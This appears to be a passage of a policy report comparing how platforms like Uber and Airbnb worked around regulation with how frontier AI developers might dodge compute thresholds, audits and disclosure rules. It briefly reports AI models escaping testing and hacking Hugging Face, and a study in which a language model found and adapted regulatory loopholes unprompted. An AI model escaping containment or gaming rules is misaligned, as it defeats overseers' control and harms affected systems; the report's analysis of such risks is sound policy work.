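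At the appeal in June 2018, the magistrate considered whether Uber was fit to hold a licence at that time. Uber conceded that TfL had been right to refuse and based its appeal on the changes it had made since. It had replaced managers and agreed to report possible crimes to the police and to give TfL an independent report on its compliance every six months. The court granted a 15-month licence, and Uber paid £425,000 towards TfL's costs.

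TfL extended Uber's licence by only two months in September 2019 and again refused to renew it that November. A flaw in Uber's systems had let unauthorised drivers put their photographs on other drivers' accounts, and those unauthorised drivers had made at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its identity and document checks before its second appeal. In September 2020 another magistrate found it fit to hold a licence despite its past failings and granted one for 18 months. TfL itself granted a 30-month licence in 2022.

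TfL technically lost both appeals but got most of what it wanted. After each refusal, Uber had to fix the problem before its appeal hearing, and passengers never lost the service. The short licences also made Uber prove itself again within a year or two. A fine would not have given TfL this leverage over Uber's later conduct.

### Which of these tools exist for AI

| Tool | Platform example | AI equivalent | Status in December 2026 |
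|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediary checks each user | Booking sites in New York | Cloud companies check who is training large models | No such duty in the EU AI Act or the three state laws |
| Register of the thing used | Numbers for homes in the EU | Register of advanced AI chips | Proposed |
| Duty to notify a regulator | Host registration | Notifying the European Commission; New York's disclosure statement | In force in the EU; from January 2027 in New York |
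| Outside audit | Uber's six-monthly reports to TfL | Yearly audits in Illinois; auditors under the White House accord | Illinois from 2028; accord deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Protected insiders | None in these cases | Whistleblower protection for AI staff | In force in California and the EU |
| Permission to operate | Uber's London licence | Approval before a model's release | Proposed in the US; China has a version |

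Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to booking sites because many developers rent chips from them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not adopted the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required similar checks on customers buying enough compute to train a covered model.

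A cloud company can count the chip-hours a customer uses more easily than it can tell what they are for. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, and serving a popular chatbot can use as many. A developer could split the run by renting 23 million hours from each of three companies, much as a London host who reaches the 90-night limit on one website moves to another. The EU's solution for short-term rentals would work here too, if each large training run had a registration number that every cloud company reported. But a developer that owns its data centres has no intermediary to check it. Google is both a developer and a cloud company, so a duty on cloud companies would make it report on itself.

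A chip register would also cover these developers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance*, recommends one as part of a package of measures against developers who might hide a training run by spreading it over many small sites. The ratings are Rahman's judgements.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
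| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server would send it a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would put the chip within 300 kilometres. Rahman notes that current chips lack this feature and most could not have it added later, so a register would have a gap for as long as today's chips remain useful.

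Proposed rules define a cluster only by its processing speed, so a developer could stay under the limit by using older chips with a lot of memory. Rahman would close this gap by also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of secretly training a 10^25 FLOP model by about half. The developer would also need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and so more staff who might report the training.

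Developers already have to notify the European Commission, and large ones will have to file a statement in New York. As with Chicago's ordinance in its first nine months, the regulator relies on companies to come forward. No cloud company, app store or business customer has to ask whether a developer has registered before dealing with it. China comes closer to New York's booking rule. Since August 2023 it has required security assessments and registration for many public AI services, and Apple removed about a hundred AI apps from its Chinese App Store just before the rules took effect. China's assessments mostly concern political and other prohibited content, but the removals show that an app store can act as a checkpoint.

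Outside auditors are due sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline comes from the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check.

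Who chooses and pays an auditor greatly affects how accurately it reports. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less. Under Illinois's independence rules, a developer will still hire and pay its own auditor.

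Whistleblowers can reveal what an auditor doesn't see. California protects some employees of frontier developers against retaliation, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, but neither pays whistleblowers for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would do the same for illegal chip exports, and Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. At those rates, the maximum penalty of $1 million under California's SB 53 would produce a reward of at most $300,000, less than some AI researchers earn in a year. A maximum EU fine on a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would produce a reward of at least €60 million.

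Requiring approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would in the United States, would give a regulator the most power over a developer. London's experience with Uber suggests granting approval for a limited period, so that a developer has to justify itself again after the public has used the model. It also suggests putting the burden of proof on the company. Uber had to show that it was fit to hold a licence, whereas under Anthropic's draft bill the government would have had to prove in court that a model was dangerous.

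Uber kept running during its appeals because millions of people relied on it. A regulator could similarly leave a released model on sale while its developer appealed, unless the danger was urgent. Nobody depends on an unreleased model, so withholding it during an appeal would mostly hurt the developer. But threatening not to renew an approval would put little pressure on a developer that had published its model's weights, because other people would still have copies.

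## How far the comparison holds

A remedy that worked on Uber would fail once a model's weights are published, and there may be other such cases. The argument from platforms to AI has five premises, and a reader could accept some and reject the rest.

1. Platform companies worked around legal lines that were cheap to dodge and expensive to obey.
2. AI developers have similar reasons to avoid the lines in AI law.
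3. The lines in AI law are as easy to dodge.
4. AI regulators can see as little of what companies do.
5. The responses that worked on platforms will work on AI developers.

### Premise 1: what the platforms did

The evidence about particular companies is good. Uber and Lyft themselves said that New York's pay rule caused the lockouts. But Uber and Airbnb became famous partly by working around rules that held their competitors back, so a history of famous platforms exaggerates how common such conduct is. Suppose 100 companies face a new rule, and 20 work around it while 80 comply. If 30 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second become famous, six of the ten famous companies will have worked around the rule, although only a fifth of all companies did.

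The companies that complied are less well known. Hailo, which started in London in 2011, sent passengers licensed black cabs. It left North America in 2014 and merged two years later with mytaxi, a German app that also used licensed taxis. Lyft bought the resulting company, FreeNow, in 2025 for about €175 million, when Uber was worth well over $150 billion. BlaBlaCar lets drivers recover only the cost of a shared journey. It defeated a lawsuit from Spanish bus companies in 2017 and reached a valuation of $2 billion in 2021. Compliance did not necessarily ruin a company, but Hailo and Just Eat both lost out to rivals that took more legal risk. Uber also had far more capital and often lower fares, so its approach to the law explains only part of the difference.

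Studies that count everybody avoid this selection problem, and they find less gaming. Most Pakistani taxpayers just above a notch stayed there, and in Chicago only the professional hosts held out until the city had data on them. Frontier developers are more like the professional hosts, because they have a lot at stake and good lawyers. The AI record may have the opposite bias and understate gaming, since the companies that file reports under SB 53 are by definition the ones that did not stay below its threshold.

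### Premise 2: the incentive to stay under

Current AI laws mostly require documents, which cost little compared with a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation. The think tank assumed that each model would need five extra staff, paid San Francisco salaries for at least three months, as well as outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system.

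| Training compute | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These shares slightly understate the burden of compliance, because the investment includes chips that the developer can reuse. The same compliance costs are about 5 per cent of the mid-2026 rental price of a single training run at 10^25 FLOP and under 1 per cent at 10^26.

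The Future Society wanted stricter rules, but Rinehart (2025), a critic of such laws, produced figures that are no larger. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, he asked several language models how many hours a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act as it stood before its amendment. They estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $56.40 an hour, the first year would cost $60,000 to $158,000. That blended wage comes from an official cost estimate for privacy rules, which AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* examines. Lawyers charging $500 an hour would raise the upper figure to $1.4 million. Language models are a weak source for these estimates, and Rinehart took their disagreement as a sign of how unpredictable the costs are.

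Yew and colleagues cite a much higher overhead, up to 17 per cent of development costs. But their other figure, €400,000, is 17 per cent of about €2.4 million, far less than any frontier model costs to develop.

At these prices, no developer has a reason to weaken a model. Under the earlier assumptions, even passing off a new model as an update is unprofitable if a report costs less than about $375,000. So the second premise is mostly false for current American state laws.

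The estimates leave out delay, which could cost a developer far more than compliance under a law that required approval before release. A developer with sales of $2 billion a month that lost 5 per cent of them during a two-month wait would lose $200 million, more than a hundred times the highest compliance cost above. Legislators have kept the costs of the present laws low by leaving out such requirements. The law firm ZwillGen lists what SB 53 dropped from SB 1047, including safety procedures before training, the ability to shut a model down fully, and penalties set as a percentage of computing cost.

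National rivalry would add to the drawbacks of delay. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes governments using AI, privacy and intellectual-property rules to compete with one another while companies try to capture those rules. Countries then have to choose between gaps that invite arbitrage and a patchwork of separate regimes, and may end up forming clubs with shared interests. An American developer can tell Congress that a three-month wait helps China, whereas Uber had no comparable argument against a taxi commission.

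Some developers have nevertheless asked for stricter rules. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, an incident that SB 53 did not cover (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The following month OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), which it had opposed a year earlier (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One of its top executives has also endorsed a federal plan for outside safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which wants a lower compute threshold, warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton 2026,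 *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

These requests are evidence against the premise, but platforms also asked for rules that suited them. Uber welcomed California's 2013 proposal to legalise its business. A developer that is already above every proposed threshold gives up little by supporting a lower one, and a fixed cost is a larger burden for smaller rivals. By The Future Society's figures, the burden relative to investment is 19 times heavier at 10^24 FLOP than at 10^26. A developer's support for a power that could quickly stop its own releases would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's leaked draft would have made that power hard to use.

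### Premise 3: how easy the lines are to dodge

The comparison with Uber's pay formula does not hold for training compute, because a developer that cuts its compute usually gets a worse model. The developer also needs a large physical facility to do the training. A cluster of 16,000 H100 chips, which takes six months to reach 10^26 FLOP, draws roughly 20 megawatts, as much as a small town.

But, as the 2026 Claude models showed, efficient developers can drop below a compute threshold without trying. In the thread started by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since make training about three times as efficient. Another developer with those methods could match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP, right at the American threshold, and any further efficiency gain would put such a model below it. Other commenters concluded that secret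 projects will be easier to run than people had assumed.

Definitions and capability triggers are easier to dodge than most platform rules were, because the company writes much of the wording. AI may also make loopholes easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-30B, to pursue goals in simulated settings governed by real past regulations. Without being prompted to look for loopholes, the model rediscovered 61 per cent of the known ones. When the researchers patched the rules, it adjusted its loopholes to fit the new wording.

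This probably matters less for the leading developers, which could already afford good lawyers, than for companies that will reach the thresholds later. Legislators can run the same search on a draft before passing it, but they would need access to a strong model, and a company can keep searching after the text is final.

### Premise 4: what regulators can see

A frontier regulator has few companies to watch, whereas New York had to police some 22,000 short-term listings and Spain's inspectors had to establish the working conditions of thousands of couriers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than ten developers with models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2025, and thought monitoring them was feasible even globally. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for the most powerful models expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time, according to interface, a European think tank, although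 about 33 models were above the EU's compute threshold in mid-2025. With 5 to 15 providers, a regulator with 30 inspectors could assign at least two to each.

Chips and electricity also leave traces, which readily reveal that a developer exists but little about an individual training run. A 20-megawatt run uses 2 per cent of the power capacity of a one-gigawatt data-centre campus, and from outside it looks much like serving customers.

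Auditors with access to the logs could do better. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record the chip-hours, owner and data of each workload, publish how they divide their compute, and have a third party check the result. They think a determined company could defeat the basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. They also warn that a company could mislead without lying outright, for instance by using outside compute or misclassifying research that makes models more capable.

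Auditing a whole company to within 6 per cent would be a great achievement. But 6 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would pay for almost three runs of 10^26 FLOP. An audit that accurate could support a threshold based on a company's total research spending, though it could not by itself show whether one model had crossed a compute threshold.

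Regulators are poorly placed to judge what a model can do, because sometimes only its developer knows. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risk and disclose evidence, while the state checks their claims. Few people can do this checking. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI.

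Outside evaluators and staff reduce the gap. METR had the right to say publicly that Anthropic had redacted its assessment and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams' (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). OpenAI and Anthropic have also published pretraining loss curves, which no law required them to do and which Kaplan says laboratories rarely share.

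All of this depends on the companies' consent. Staff can speak without it, but they take a risk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with losing their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks. Insiders can alert a regulator to a problem, but the regulator then needs the power to demand the records. The European Commission has that power, and the American states have much less of it.

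### Premise 5: whether the same responses will work

Many responses to the platforms came after the harm. New York repaired its pay formula about 15 months after the lockouts began, and Glovo has had to pay contributions for years when it treated couriers as self-employed. Drivers lost income in the meantime, but a city can raise pay later, and a flat rented to tourists can later go to a tenant. By contrast, a regulator cannot recall a copied AI model or undo a cyberattack.

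Some platform harms were permanent too. Sofia Liu died before California closed the gap in its insurance rules, and many taxi owners never recovered what they had paid for a medallion. AI differs in scale and speed. If California amended SB 53 in 2027, the change would normally take effect 18 months after the Hugging Face incident. In that time, the compute needed to match a given model falls about fourfold on the slower estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, and about fifteenfold on the faster one. By then, many more developers could build a model like the ones that escaped.

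Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the AI Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. For example, they could fall under the exclusion for models that a company uses purely internally.

The responses most likely to carry over are those that apply before a release, as London's licence applied before a ride and New York's booking check before a stay. A presumption also works in advance if a company must rebut it before going ahead. Back payments carry over only as a deterrent, since money can't undo a catastrophe. Governments that fear falling behind rivals may not use even the best of these tools.

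### Predictions

The five premises lead to different forecasts for different kinds of line. The probabilities below are rough judgements. Those for approval rules and Congress assume such a law passes.

| Line | Prediction | What would count against it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold with disclosure duties | By the end of 2028, no evidence emerges that a developer cut a training run to stay below 10^26 FLOP | Planning documents or staff testimony show such a cut, or several developers report totals between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 | 85% |
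| Compute threshold with approval before release | Within 18 months of the rule taking effect, a leading developer designs a model to fit under it | Developers keep sending models for approval and none appears just below the line | 60% |
| Definitions | By the end of 2027, a watchdog or regulator accuses a large developer of releasing a stronger model as an "update", "preview" or test without the required report | Every release that beats the developer's previous best comes with a report on the day | 75% |
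| Capability triggers | By the end of 2027, a large developer narrows a trigger, or adds a condition to it, within three months of a model approaching it | Triggers only become stricter, or developers declare them met before outside evaluators do | 70% |
| Audits of safety frameworks | By mid-2029, no published audit under the Illinois law reports a serious breach | Two or more audits do | 70% |
| The text of the law | If Congress passes a frontier AI law before January 2029, it has a higher threshold, smaller penalties or weaker blocking powers than the bill as introduced | The final law is at least as strict on all three | 85% |

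The first prediction goes against a simple reading of the platform cases, and it depends on disclosure being a light burden. An early test is close. Nesov expects a large Anthropic pretraining run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 15 times SB 53's threshold, and a run that large would be hard to reconcile with the company shrinking its models to avoid reports. The prediction is still the hardest to check because outsiders would seldom see the planning documents. A lack of evidence that firms are shrinking their models is therefore weaker support for it than a disclosed run above the threshold.

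The forecasts about definitions and capability triggers best test the comparison with platforms. Anyone can check them because large developers must publish changes to their frameworks. If developers go through 2027 without a serious dispute over definitions or triggers, the platform cases were a poor guide to these companies, even where the companies write the definitions themselves. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its own research threshold. This already counts somewhat against the forecast about triggers, which is why that forecast's probability is not higher.
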